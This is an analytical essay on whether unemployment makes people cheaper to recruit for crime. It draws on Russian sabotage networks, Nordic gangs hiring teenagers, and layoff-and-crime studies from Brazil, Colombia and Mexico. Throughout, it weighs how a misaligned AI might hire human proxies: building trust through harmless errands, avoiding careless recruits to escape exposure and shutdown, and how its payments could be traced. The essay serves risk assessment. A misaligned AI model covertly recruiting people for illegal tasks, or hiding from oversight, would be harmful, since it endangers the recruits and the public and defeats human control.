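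Recruiters have offered a few dollars for spraying graffiti, $400 for putting up a camera, and up to $10,000 for murder and other serious crimes. A Canadian teenager got about $600 for reconnaissance in Poland, and three saboteurs in another case got about $1,000 each.

Most of this money is compensation for risk. Installing a camera might take an hour, which would cost perhaps $25 as ordinary work, so about $375 of the $400 compensates the recruit for the danger and for not asking questions. If a recession halved the ordinary wage, the price would fall by only about 3 per cent, unless people also became willing to take the same risk for less.

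The premiums are still small for what the recruits risk. Someone who expected to go to prison for murder probably wouldn't do it for $10,000. Those who accept such offers presumably think they won't be caught, or don't think much about it. A recruiter may gain more from people who misjudge the danger than from people who need the money, though some people can fit both descriptions.

A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money is the main motive in about 95 per cent of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one person's estimate for one country, and it doesn't show how many recruits needed the money, since people with comfortable incomes also commit crimes for pay. Defendants may also prefer to say they did it for money because loyalty to Russia could look worse in court.

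Evidence from Germany points more towards ideology. Hans Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project says that recruiters find most of the agents there through Russia-friendly Telegram channels, where the recruits have already expressed pro-Russian views. In 2025, Euronews described recruits as motivated as much by money as by ideology. These accounts may all be partly right. If a recruiter advertises only where people already sympathise with Russia, the people who see the offer will be sympathisers, even if everyone who accepts does it for the money.

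#### Lower offers for Ukrainians

One workshop participant told RUSI that recruiters often offer Ukrainians about 10 per cent of what recruits in Western Europe get. This is the strongest evidence here on pay, and it suggests that people with worse alternatives take similar risks for much less money.

However, the remark is hard to interpret. It compares what recruiters offer one group with what they pay another, without indicating how many Ukrainians refuse, and the jobs may also differ. If the participant meant people living in Ukraine, the gap may be fully explained by ordinary wages there, which are only a small fraction of those in Western Europe. If the participant meant refugees in Poland or Germany, the gap is harder to explain by wages alone, and legal insecurity or pressure on relatives at home could contribute.

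Unemployment is also only one of a refugee's difficulties. A refugee with a job may still have no savings, speak little of the local language and worry about being sent home. A German office worker who loses a job to AI would usually have benefits, family nearby and a secure right to stay, so there is no reason to expect the price of hiring that person to fall by 90%.

#### Promises instead of pay

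Several recruits never got the money they were promised. Recruiters promised an 18-year-old €10,000, but he received only a used car. A Lithuanian court later convicted him of setting fire to a shop in Vilnius. The going wage hardly matters to a recruiter who doesn't intend to pay, because promising more costs him nothing. But people who need money may be more willing to believe the promise, which helps such a recruiter.

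On RentAHuman, hirers who cheated may have driven workers away from the whole site. Russian recruiters can probably keep cheating their recruits for longer, because someone who has committed arson can't easily complain in public about not getting paid.

### Who takes the jobs

ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updates the list that ICCT and GLOBSEC keep of attacks and plots in Europe with links to Russia. It counts 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026 and 172 people involved in them. About 95 per cent of these people had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. ICCT judges money to be the most important motive overall, but describes several kinds of recruit, which overlap:

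| Kind of recruit | Number among the 172 | What ICCT reports about money |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 11 | Many were in vulnerable situations and wanted quick cash |
| Settled migrants from former Soviet states | The largest group | Often unemployed, in debt or in blue-collar jobs |
| People with a criminal record | 44 | No separate figures |
| Supporters of the Kremlin | 26 | Often several thousand euros each |
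| People who travelled to the country for the attack | About half | Mostly a few hundred euros each |

The second row is the most relevant to labour market slack. Most of these migrants were between their thirties and fifties, and ICCT describes them as living in precarious conditions, "often unemployed, indebted, or working in blue-collar jobs". That description covers a lot of people, and ICCT doesn't say how many were unemployed. Any figure would also need a baseline, because finding 30 per cent of the Ukrainian recruits out of work would mean little if 30 per cent of all Ukrainian refugees of the same age were also out of work.

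Some individual cases fit the recruitment claim well. Firstpost reports that Oleh, an unemployed 19-year-old in Ukraine with a new baby, found an offer of $1,000 on Telegram. The job was to travel to another city, pick up a bag containing a canister of paint and spray the paint outside a police station. Such high pay for a few minutes' work might have made someone with a steady income suspicious. Ukrainian authorities believe that Russia uses recruits like him in attacks much more dangerous than the recruits realise.

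The Kremlin supporters fit the pattern less well. They were paid more than most, although people who believe in a cause might be expected to ask for less. This is probably because they carried out more ambitious attacks. In all but one case they knew they were working for Russia, and some offered their services unprompted. ICCT counts Earl's group among these volunteers, whereas Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted Earl. The three who lit the fire in London may have had different reasons from the man who hired them.

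More than a quarter of the recruits had a criminal record, and Russian handlers organised several operations through people in prison. Prisoners have no lawful job to lose, but they would be just as available when unemployment was low. People with convictions may also know others who will commit crimes for money, so the recruiter doesn't have to find them.

Some recruits joined through people they already knew, not through strangers online. Roughly 90 per cent of the recruits acted with at least one other person, and friends played a crucial part in recruiting the youngest. Some refugees from occupied parts of Ukraine heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. An AI system has no such acquaintances. It could pay people to recruit their friends, but each friend recruited would be another person who knew about the scheme.

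#### Recruits who come back

Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied a separate dataset of 145 low-level agents. They are mostly men in their mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians are heavily overrepresented. Most of the agents are of working age, so the labour market could affect them.

More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in more than one country. An earlier version of the study, *Russia's disposable agents* (2025), covered 127 people. The final article's title, *Russia's low-level agents*, fits the findings better because recruiters went back to some of the same people.

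Repeat hiring makes labor-market slack less important, because a recruiter who already knows a reliable person doesn't need many new applicants. Unemployment may help bring someone to a first job but have little to do with later ones. ICCT found a related pattern, in which recruits began with small, simple jobs and moved on to more serious and better-paid ones. By then, the recruiter has some idea of who will do the work, and the recruit has already broken the law.

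Schuurman also found that the networks are hierarchical and divided into separate parts. Intelligence officers mostly work through handlers and intermediaries, so the payment to the person who commits the vandalism or arson is only part of the cost. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* describes one intermediary, a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. An AI agent could do much of the intermediaries' messaging itself, at almost no cost.

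### Attacks and unemployment rates

A rough comparison of countries does not show more attacks where unemployment is higher, though one might expect that if unemployment had a large effect. No published study seems to have tested this. Poland had 31 of the 151 incidents, the most of any country, although its unemployment rate has been around 3 per cent, one of the lowest in the EU. France came second with 20 and has a much higher rate. Germany, with low unemployment, and Lithuania, with a higher rate and a far smaller population, had 15 each.

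ICCT concludes that a country's support for Ukraine is the most important factor in where Russia attacks. That makes sense, because Russia chooses its targets for political reasons and then finds people to attack them.

Economic conditions where recruits live would be a better guide to recruitment than conditions where they attack. About half of the recruits came from outside the country they attacked, particularly from Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria. Bulgaria has had fairly low unemployment for several years but also some of the lowest wages in the EU. A few hundred euros for a short trip may appeal to a Bulgarian with a job but not to a laid-off German on benefits. This fits the idea that people with poor alternatives are cheaper to hire, but it suggests that low wages can have this effect even without unemployment.

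One case fits better with the idea that unemployment makes people easier to recruit. In September 2024, two pairs of attackers tried to set fire to a Lithuanian company that made military equipment for Ukraine. They were a Spanish citizen, a man with Spanish and Colombian nationality, and two others who had travelled from Spain, which has long had one of the highest unemployment rates in Europe. But a Colombian intermediary was also based in Spain, so the attackers may have come from there because of his contacts.

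The timing also gives the claim little support. Serious attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while unemployment in the EU as a whole was close to its lowest on record. Unemployment could still have had some effect that Russia's growing demand for saboteurs hid.

All these comparisons also depend on who gets caught. Riehle points out that the known cases leave out unidentified recruits, some of whom may be moving on to more complex work. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely found out who was responsible, whereas ICCT lists 15 incidents in Germany over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but the known cases are probably a small part of the total. One reason, according to RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, is that police may investigate a warehouse fire simply as arson and never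 connect it with anything else.

Recruits who get caught are probably less careful than the rest. They may also be poorer, if poor recruits take the jobs with the greatest chance of arrest. Lists of those caught would then exaggerate how much financial need matters. Better evidence would come from comparing recruits with similar people who saw the same offers and turned them down, or from following workers before and after they lost their jobs, as some studies of ordinary crime have done.

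### Teenagers hired for violence

Criminal gangs in Sweden and neighbouring countries use much the same method to hire teenagers. OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* reports offers of up to €20,000 to children as young as 13 for shootings, bombings and arson. Many of the recruits never meet the people giving the orders. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this "violence as a service". Good Morning America reports that Europol investigators have linked minors to at least 10 contract killings in Western Europe since April 2025.

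No measure of unemployment includes 13-year-olds, who are too young to be in the labour market and have no wage to compare with a gang's offer. Gangs still offer these children up to €20,000, twice the highest offer in RUSI's paper, which suggests that a poor alternative isn't enough to make someone cheap to hire. That figure is only an upper limit, and the gangs may cheat their recruits as Russia does, but they seem to want teenagers for reasons other than price.

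Recruiters target young people partly because they face lighter penalties, particularly in Sweden. According to Professional Security, Europol also found that young recruits tend to know little about the wider network, so they have little to tell the police. Many spend a lot of time on the apps that recruiters use, and may see an offer of easy money as harmless. Europol's statement in Albanian Daily News' *Eight Countries Launch Operational Taskforce to Tackle Violence-as-a-service* lists status and a sense of belonging among the rewards, along with money.

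Unemployment could still contribute indirectly. Sweden has one of the higher youth unemployment rates in the EU, which may matter for recruits aged 17 or 18, and a parent's job loss can leave any family short of money. But the 13-year-olds would be just as easy to recruit if the job market fully recovered. Minors also appear in the sabotage cases. They make up nearly a quarter of the recruits inside Ukraine, according to Firstpost, and a smaller share of the 172 people ICCT studied.

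Teenagers may be less likely than unemployed adults to scrutinize an offer from an AI recruiter. A child who is under no financial pressure may still not ask who is paying, because of inexperience.

### Failures, arrests and the cost of being noticed

People hired this way often do the job badly. In the first attempt on the Lithuanian company, the attackers did not destroy the equipment, and in the second they failed to set it on fire. Because q in the cost formula was low, the recruiter paid for repeated attempts. Russian military intelligence also paid to send a Cuban to check the damage.

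An earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count gives a higher success rate. *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that recruits carried out 89 of 110 known attacks and the authorities foiled 21, which would put q at about 81 per cent. The real figure is almost certainly lower, because intelligence services keep some foiled plots secret and a recruit who backs out may leave no trace.

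Arrests are common enough to add to the cost of hiring saboteurs. In October 2025 a Polish court convicted three Ukrainians of sabotage, and a British court sentenced five men over the London fire. A German court convicted another Ukrainian in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot* (2026). The Europol taskforce on hired violence reported 280 arrests in its first year, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). By then the taskforce had identified more than 1,400 people.

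Police also pursue the recruiters. In August and September 2026, they arrested five suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). If the recruiter were an AI system, police could not arrest it, but they could trace its messages and payments to an account or a computer that somebody can shut down.

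Russia can tolerate failures because it benefits from some of them. RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) quotes Kinga Redlowska, a co-author of the RUSI paper, as saying that "[e]ven failed or low-impact attacks" help Russia by creating fear and using up police time. By contrast, an AI system that needed a parcel would gain nothing if its courier was arrested while trying to collect it.

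Exposure also does Russia relatively little harm. After an explosion on a railway line in November 2025, Poland blamed Russian intelligence and closed the last Russian consulate in the country. Russia denies such accusations, and it can keep recruiting. A misaligned AI that risked being shut down if exposed would have a strong reason to avoid careless strangers, even very cheap ones, and to spend more on people it had tested or on errands that looked ordinary.

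## Layoffs and crime in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico

Unlike lists of captured saboteurs, records of whole workforces include people who lost a job and did not turn to crime. Economists have used these records to study whether job loss makes people more willing to break the law, mostly by looking at ordinary crimes such as theft and drug dealing.

Much of this research builds on a model by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. In this model, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

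Suppose an offence pays Y, the chance of conviction is c, and a conviction costs the offender the equivalent of F in money. Lawful work would bring in w over the same time. The offence is worth Y − cF on average, so a person who cares only about averages commits it if

**Y − cF > w, which is the same as Y > w + cF**

The right-hand side is the person's reservation wage for the crime. It corresponds to w + r in the cost formula, and cF is the part of the risk premium that compensates for legal risk.

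For example, a man who earns $100 a day and sees a 2 per cent chance of a punishment that would cost him $10,000 would want more than $300 for a day's crime. If he loses his job and can make only $20 a day from odd jobs, his price falls to $220. If losing the job accounted for $3,000 of the punishment, F is now $7,000 and his price falls further, to $160, about half the original $300.

This is the opportunity cost effect, the tendency of people to turn to crime or armed groups when lawful work pays less or disappears. Job loss could also increase crime by leaving people without cash for food and rent, giving them more idle time to get into trouble, or making them angry and distressed. Only some of these effects would make them cheaper to hire.

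### Separating cause from coincidence

Between 1991 and 2017, the share of Brazilian men in work fell from 78 to 66 per cent, and the homicide rate rose from 18.5 to about 30 per 100,000 people. Both trends are consistent with Becker's theory, but they may have coincided by chance, and violence can also drive employers away. Comparing individuals has a similar problem. An employer may dismiss a man because he steals, and his dishonesty would then explain both the lost job and a later conviction.

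Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, avoid much of this problem by studying mass layoffs, which they define as cases where a firm with at least 15 workers dismisses a third or more of them within a year. A firm in that much trouble usually dismisses honest and dishonest workers alike.

The researchers paired each laid-off man with one of the same age who had similar pay, had spent as long in his job, and worked in the same state and industry at a firm of similar size. The second man kept his job that year, and his firm had no mass layoffs. They then compared how the two groups' prosecution rates changed.

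Comparing changes was important because, even before the layoffs, the men who kept their jobs were about 25 per cent less likely to face prosecution than the men who lost theirs. That gap stayed steady until the layoffs and widened afterwards, which suggests that job loss caused the increase.

### Twelve more prosecutions per 10,000 men

The main comparison covers about 1.2 million men who lost full-time private-sector jobs in mass layoffs between 2012 and 2014, and the same number who did not. Job loss raised a man's chance of prosecution in a given year by 0.12 percentage points, from 0.52 per cent. This 23 per cent increase lasted for the four years the data cover.

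The same results look much less dramatic as numbers of people:

| Type of offence | Prosecuted per 10,000 men in the year before the layoff | Extra per year because of the layoff | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| Economic, such as theft or drug trafficking | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Violent | 15 | 2 to 3 | 17% |
| Other, such as traffic offences | 18 | 3 | 18% |

Of 10,000 laid-off men, about 64 faced prosecution in a typical year. About 52 of those 64 would have been prosecuted even if they had kept their jobs.

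These numbers are too low because many court records omit the defendant's name. Britto and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would roughly double them, to about 24 extra prosecutions per 10,000 men. Many offenders are also never prosecuted. If courts prosecuted only one in ten, the layoffs would still have led only about 240 men in 10,000, or 2.4 per cent, to commit an offence.

By the uncorrected figures, if a million men lost their jobs, the number prosecuted each year would rise by about 1,200, or about a quarter, from the roughly 5,200 expected without layoffs. A recruiter who needed ten people willing to break the law would therefore have had plenty of candidates even without the layoffs.

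The increase was concentrated among young men and recent hires. Education and previous pay made little difference, though one might expect the poorest workers to react most. Britto and colleagues suggest that these workers have less in savings and get smaller severance payments.

The increase could reflect police watching unemployed men more closely rather than more crime. That is less likely to explain cases where the police caught someone in the act, which rose even more, by 134 per cent. The study also leaves out people in informal jobs, which made up about 45 per cent of Brazilian employment in 2012, and men who shared their full name with someone else. Including men whose names were unique only within their state did not change the results.

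### When the benefits ran out

Brazil pays unemployment benefits for three to five months, at about 80 per cent of the worker's old salary on average. A worker who has claimed before can claim again only if the two layoffs are at least 16 months apart. Workers laid off a few days before the 16 months are up get little or nothing, but they are otherwise much like those laid off a few days later, who qualify. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the benefits.

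Britto and colleagues compared about 271,000 workers within 60 days either side of the cut-off. Those who qualified were 21 per cent less likely to be prosecuted in the first six months, at about 29 per 10,000 compared with 37. This cancelled out the usual effect of job loss. The evidence is weaker than for the layoffs, though, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time. The effect was clearer among workers under 30, who were 30 per cent less likely to be prosecuted, and there was no clear effect among older workers.

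The effect of the benefits did not last. For people who had used up all five months of payments, arrests in the act rose by 36 per cent once the payments stopped, and by 55 per cent among the young.

This helps separate the effect of needing cash from the effect of idle time. People who qualified for benefits worked 39 per cent fewer months in the first half-year and stayed unemployed 25 per cent longer. They still committed less crime, which suggests that idle time was not the main cause. The results for laid-off workers' sons support the same conclusion. Sons living at home were 18 per cent more likely to be prosecuted after a parent's layoff, although their own employment had not changed.

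The result also shows a gap in the simple version of Becker's model. In Brazil, an arrest doesn't end a person's benefits, so they receive the benefit b whether or not they commit a crime. The condition becomes Y + b − cF > w + b, and b cancels out, so someone who cared only about averages would be just as willing to commit the crime as before. Crime fell anyway, probably because $300 means more to a person who can't pay the rent than to one who can. Becker's full model can include this because it compares how much people value the money, not just the amounts.

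This suggests that the danger of recruitment depends more on how long people have been without money than on how many are out of work. Two countries could have the same unemployment rate and very different numbers of people desperate enough to take an illegal job. Idle time could still matter for lawful errands, since even a person with enough to live on might collect a parcel to fill an afternoon.

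The findings from Brazil also may not apply to richer countries. Britto and colleagues note that a study of Danish workers found no effect of unemployment benefits on crime.

### Medellín, where gangs look for idle men

In *Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (2021), Khanna, Medina and colleagues used a similar method in Medellín, a city with a long history of gang violence. They followed 457,096 workers at 11,739 firms and compared those whose firms dismissed 30 to 90 per cent of their staff in 2010 with those at other firms. Their data cover arrests from 2006 to 2015, and they counted only each person's first arrest.

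In Colombia, the chance of arrest rose by 47 per cent in the year of the layoff and was still 35 per cent higher the year after. The first-year increase was about twice Brazil's in percentage terms, but the starting rate was only 0.16 per cent, so it amounted to seven or eight extra arrests per 10,000 workers. The two countries' figures are not fully comparable, because the Colombian sample includes women, whom the police rarely arrest. It also seems to include people who kept their jobs at the affected firms, so the effect on those who lost them may be larger.

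Here too, access to money seems to have mattered. Among workers with no consumer credit before the layoff, arrests rose by 63 per cent. People who can borrow differ in many ways from people who can't, so the researchers also used a 2009 reform that let some shops and finance companies become banks. These new banks opened 19 branches in Medellín by the end of 2011. People who happened to live near a branch could borrow more easily, and job loss led to fewer arrests among people whose distance from a branch predicted more credit than among others. But distance predicted borrowing only modestly well, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

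The availability of other jobs may also have helped. Arrests rose by 70 per cent among people from shrinking industries but did not clearly rise among those from growing ones. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Medellín is especially relevant because some of its criminals are recruited. Khanna and colleagues cite interviews in which gang members say recruiters were friendly to young men who hung around the neighbourhood, invited them over and gave them a bit of money. A man with a reasonable job was not there when the recruiters came. This fits the numbers version of the claim, in which job loss gives a recruiter more people to choose from.

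The study gives less support to the idea that unemployment makes recruits cheaper to hire. Ordinary members of the street gangs earned well above the national minimum wage, and often more than people with the same education earned in lawful jobs. The gangs used unemployment to find recruits, but there is no sign that they used it to hire them cheaply. They might have had to pay even more if jobs had been plentiful, but the study has no data on that.

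The arrest records also don't show how many laid-off workers joined a gang. *Formal Employment and Organized Crime*, by Khanna, Medina and colleagues, is more helpful on this point. It examines a Colombian rule that gave benefits to people who scored below a cut-off on a poverty index, but only if they had no formal job. Just below the cut-off, fewer people had formal jobs and more were arrested for organised crime, but crimes of impulse or opportunity did not increase. This is fairly direct evidence that weaker ties to lawful work can lead people into crimes that somebody else organises.

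### Lost factory jobs and drug routes in Mexico

*The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) studied towns and cities instead of individuals. Mexican factories sell much of what they make to the United States, where they compete with Chinese factories. As Chinese exports grew, Mexican towns and cities that made the same goods as China lost more jobs than those that made different goods.

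For each of about 520 urban municipalities, the researchers used its initial mix of industries and the overall growth of Chinese exports to predict how much new competition it would face. They then studied only the part of the job losses that this prediction explained. Mexican drug gangs don't influence how much China exports, so these losses are unlikely to be a result of local violence.

Between 2007 and 2010, a loss of factory jobs equal to about 5 per cent of the local non-farm workforce led to an estimated 5.4 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people, compared with an average increase of 15 over the period. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero, but the effects on all homicides were clearer for 1998 to 2003 and for 1998 to 2013. In the 15 years before 2007, homicide rates in the places that later lost jobs had changed much like those elsewhere.

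In places with no drug trafficking group at the start, job losses had no effect on homicides. In places with a major trafficking organisation, the same loss of jobs led to about 30 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people, though this estimate is also imprecise. This is the most useful result for the recruitment claim, because unemployment seems to have increased violence where criminal groups were already hiring.

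Dell and colleagues offer an explanation close to the pay version of the claim. Traffickers employ more lookouts than any other kind of worker, and lookouts have to know the area and blend in, so traffickers can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When local factories close, lookouts become cheaper to hire and a route through the town becomes more profitable. Rival groups then fight over it. Cocaine seizures rose in the same places, which suggests that more cocaine was passing through.

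That explanation is plausible, but nobody observed what the lookouts earned. The researchers inferred from killings and seizures that labour had become cheaper. Violence can also rise when traffickers have more reason to hire, even if workers' other options stay the same. Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026) quotes a newer paper on the 1994 trade agreement. That paper found that drug-related homicides rose by 26 per cent along likely trafficking routes. According to the paper, changes in workers' opportunity costs can't explain the rise, and the open border probably caused it by making trafficking more profitable.

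It is unclear whether a town where an AI system recruits would resemble one with traffickers or one without. The AI could advertise and hire at almost no cost, and so help unemployed people find illegal work much as a gang does. But it would not have a gang's local contacts, reputation or means of punishing people who talk to the police. If those are what turned unemployment into violence in Mexico, an AI recruiter would gain less from a factory closure than a gang would.

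### Low pay and the hope of promotion

Some criminal organisations pay their workers badly. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) analyses the accounts of a street gang in Chicago. Members earned slightly more on average than they could have in legal jobs, but the leaders took a large share. The street sellers made about the minimum wage or less, far too little to make up for the risk of prison or death.

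Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that the main economic attraction was the chance of becoming rich later, though they doubt that money alone can explain why people joined. In Becker's terms, part of Y was the chance of promotion. Suppose a seller had a one in twenty chance of reaching a position worth an extra $100,000. This would be worth $5,000 on average, so he might accept $50 a week less than his usual price for about two years.

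A one-off errand for a stranger online offers no higher position to reach and no rich boss down the street to show that people reach it. An AI system could promise more work or a large reward later, as some Russian recruiters did, but a sensible worker would not accept much less pay now in return for a promise from an account that could disappear. The payment for the task therefore has to cover the whole risk premium. Street sellers' wages would understate what such a task costs, even in a city with high unemployment.

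An AI system would resemble the gang more if it had a longer relationship with the worker. If it paid reliably for ten harmless errands, the worker might accept a bad rate for the eleventh to keep a good client.

### No data on the price of hired help

The Brazilian and Colombian studies count people arrested or charged, and the Mexican study counts killings and seized drugs. None of them measured how much anyone asked to be paid. If job loss made people cheaper to hire, we would expect crime to rise after it, but the rise doesn't show how much cheaper they became.

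The crime figures alone aren't enough to work out how much less a recruiter could pay after layoffs, because that also depends on how strongly pay affects the number of people willing to commit a crime (the labour supply elasticity). Suppose job loss gives a recruiter 23 per cent more willing people at the same pay. If the elasticity is 5, the recruiter could cut pay by only about 4 per cent before losing the extra people. If it is 1, the cut could be 19 per cent. At the 0.1 that economists found on Mechanical Turk, it could be 87 per cent.

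Much of the crime also had no recruiter. In the supplement to Britto and colleagues (2022), threats make up 10.9 per cent of all prosecutions in Brazil, theft 9.4, assault 7.4 and robbery 6.5, and people mostly commit these crimes on their own initiative. Drug trafficking, at 10 per cent, is the largest category that usually involves a supplier or a boss. Drug offences rose by a little over half after a layoff, so trafficking probably accounts for only about three of the twelve extra prosecutions per 10,000 men. Robbery rose much more, by 91 per cent.

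A robber chooses the place and the moment and keeps what he takes. Someone hired for an illegal job has to follow instructions, meet a deadline, send proof and trust a stranger to pay. Some people who would commit a robbery would not take such a job, or would do it badly. Joining an armed group is closer to what the recruitment claim describes in this respect, since people who join have agreed to take orders.

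Some of the extra crime brought in no money. After mass layoffs in Brazil, traffic offences rose by 12 per cent and prosecutions for failing to obey an official order rose by 44 per cent. Britto and colleagues take this as a sign of psychological stress. A distressed person may be easier to talk into something reckless, but also more likely to miss an appointment or quarrel with a clerk, so distress could raise or lower the cost of a completed task.

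The studies provide no evidence about unwitting proxies, because a laid-off worker who collects a parcel without knowing what it is for has committed no crime and would not appear in any of these records.

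## Jobs and recruitment into armed groups

Governments and aid agencies spend heavily on jobs in war zones, hoping that young men with work will stay out of armed groups. If they are right, unemployment should also help other recruiters who need people to take orders and run risks, including a misaligned AI. Studies of farm prices and an experiment with former fighters mostly support the idea that work keeps people out of armed groups. But in three recent wars, attacks on government forces tended to fall when unemployment rose.

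In a war, the opportunity cost effect works much as it does in crime. In *Do Working Men Rebel?*, Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009) give each potential fighter a threshold wage, above which he would rather work than fight. The threshold depends on factors such as his politics and attitude to violence. Suppose 1,000 men have thresholds spread evenly between nothing and $10 a day. At a wage of $8, 200 of them would rather fight, and at $6, 400 would. Some of these men may have jobs, because low pay can leave a man below his threshold just as unemployment can.

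Having more men willing to fight leads to more violence only if an armed group was short of recruits. A group with more volunteers than guns gains little from another volunteer. Berman and colleagues also question the common assumptions that fighting is a full-time occupation and that it takes little skill.

Two forces work against the opportunity cost effect. Armed groups have more to seize in a richer area, so violence can rise when the economy is doing well. Poverty also makes people more willing to sell information, so a government can find fighters more cheaply when unemployment is high.

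### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared the opportunity cost effect with the attraction of loot. (Oeindrila Dube is not the Dube who studied Mechanical Turk.) In Colombia's civil war, left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries, and both funded themselves partly through theft. Thieves drilled so many holes in the main oil pipeline that people called it "the flute". Six mayors of oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of over half their municipal budgets.

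In the model that Dube and Vargas use, people choose between working and looting, and they switch until both pay the same. Suppose N people live in an area, n of them fight, and the fighters take a share T of all income. The wage is w, and R is the income from capital such as oil wells. Each fighter gets T/n of the total income, which is R + w(N − n), and each worker keeps (1 − T)w. Setting these equal and simplifying gives

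**T/n = 1 / (N + R/w)**

Each extra fighter adds less to the loot than the one before, so T/n falls as n rises. If R rises or w falls, the right-hand side shrinks, and more people fight until T/n has fallen to match. Halving the wage has the same effect as doubling the income from capital, because only their ratio matters.

Colombian coffee grows on steep slopes and people pick it by hand, so a lower coffee price mainly lowers wages. Oil production needs few workers, so a higher oil price mainly raises R. The model therefore predicts more violence in both cases.

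Dube and Vargas tested this with records of over 21,000 war-related events in more than 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. The records came from newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas. When coffee prices changed, the researchers checked whether violence changed more in municipalities that grew more coffee, and they did the same for oil. This method controls for lasting differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole country.

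Colombia exports enough coffee that its war could have affected the world price, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only the price changes that exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia could explain. In another check, they used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow, in case farmers had planted more of it in safer places.

Their final estimates, published in 2013, compare producing municipalities with the rest:

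| Price change | Type of violence | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in coffee prices, 1997 to 2003 | Guerrilla attacks | 18% |
| | Paramilitary attacks | 31% |
| | Clashes between armed groups or with the government | 22% |
| | Deaths | 14% |
| Rise in oil prices, 1998 to 2005 | Paramilitary attacks | 14% |

The reported 68 per cent fall in coffee prices is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about half. The average municipality had a little over one guerrilla attack every two years, so an 18 per cent increase means roughly one more attack per decade. In the 2008 draft, the coffee effects were only 4 to 8 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

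The evidence on causes also fits the model. Rural wages fell more in coffee areas, while local governments in oil areas collected more money. Satellite images did not show more coca planting in coffee areas, which makes it less likely that the violence came from farmers replacing coffee with coca, the plant used to make cocaine. The same pattern appeared for other products. Higher prices for crops such as sugar and tobacco reduced violence, while higher prices for coal and gold increased it.

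Dube and Vargas conclude that violence rose in coffee areas because recruits had become cheaper. That is plausible, but they measured the wages of ordinary rural workers, not fighters. Paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. Some former guerrillas said they received no salary, only food, clothing and occasional payments, which could still attract people in a bad year. Like the gangs in Medellín, the groups may have found more recruits without paying each one less.

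Automation could lower wages while raising the income from capital, like a coffee slump and an oil boom at the same time. Both usually fall in a recession, so under this model automation would make looting more attractive than a recession that cut wages equally. But the model leaves out policing, and a rich country can spend much more on guarding its wealth than a Colombian oil town could. An AI system that pays helpers a fixed sum for an errand doesn't offer them a share of the loot, so the fall in wages matters more to its recruitment than the rise in capital income.

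### How well the pattern holds elsewhere

In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies with designs similar to the Colombian one. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of these on a common scale. The average effect on conflict across all commodities was close to zero, but farm products and oil had opposite effects.

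| Commodity | Estimates | Average effect in these studies | Average effect allowing for differences between places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009, not clearly different from zero |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand or with simple tools | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004, less certain |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003, not clearly different from zero |

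The numbers are changes in conflict, measured in standard deviations, when prices rise by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something typically varies. Even small effects on this scale can mean large changes in conflict when prices move a lot. Blair and colleagues estimate that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

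The third column gives more weight to precise estimates and describes only the studies in the sample. The fourth treats those studies as examples from a wider range of places, so it is a better guide to a new place. For farm products, Blair and colleagues also estimate that the variation in the true effect is more than three times the size of the average effect, which is −0.009. Taken at face value, this means that higher farm prices would increase conflict in about four places out of ten.

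Some exceptions may have an explanation. Higher banana prices in the Philippines led to more conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit, and one study argues that wheat farming in Afghanistan needs relatively little labour. But researchers offered these explanations after seeing the results, and few studies directly measure how much labour a crop needs.

Higher prices for diamonds and gold led, on balance, to slightly more conflict. Small-scale mining employs many people, so higher prices should draw some of them away from armed groups, but these minerals are also easy to steal and carry. Better pay for honest work may not be enough to keep people out of armed groups when those groups are also earning more.

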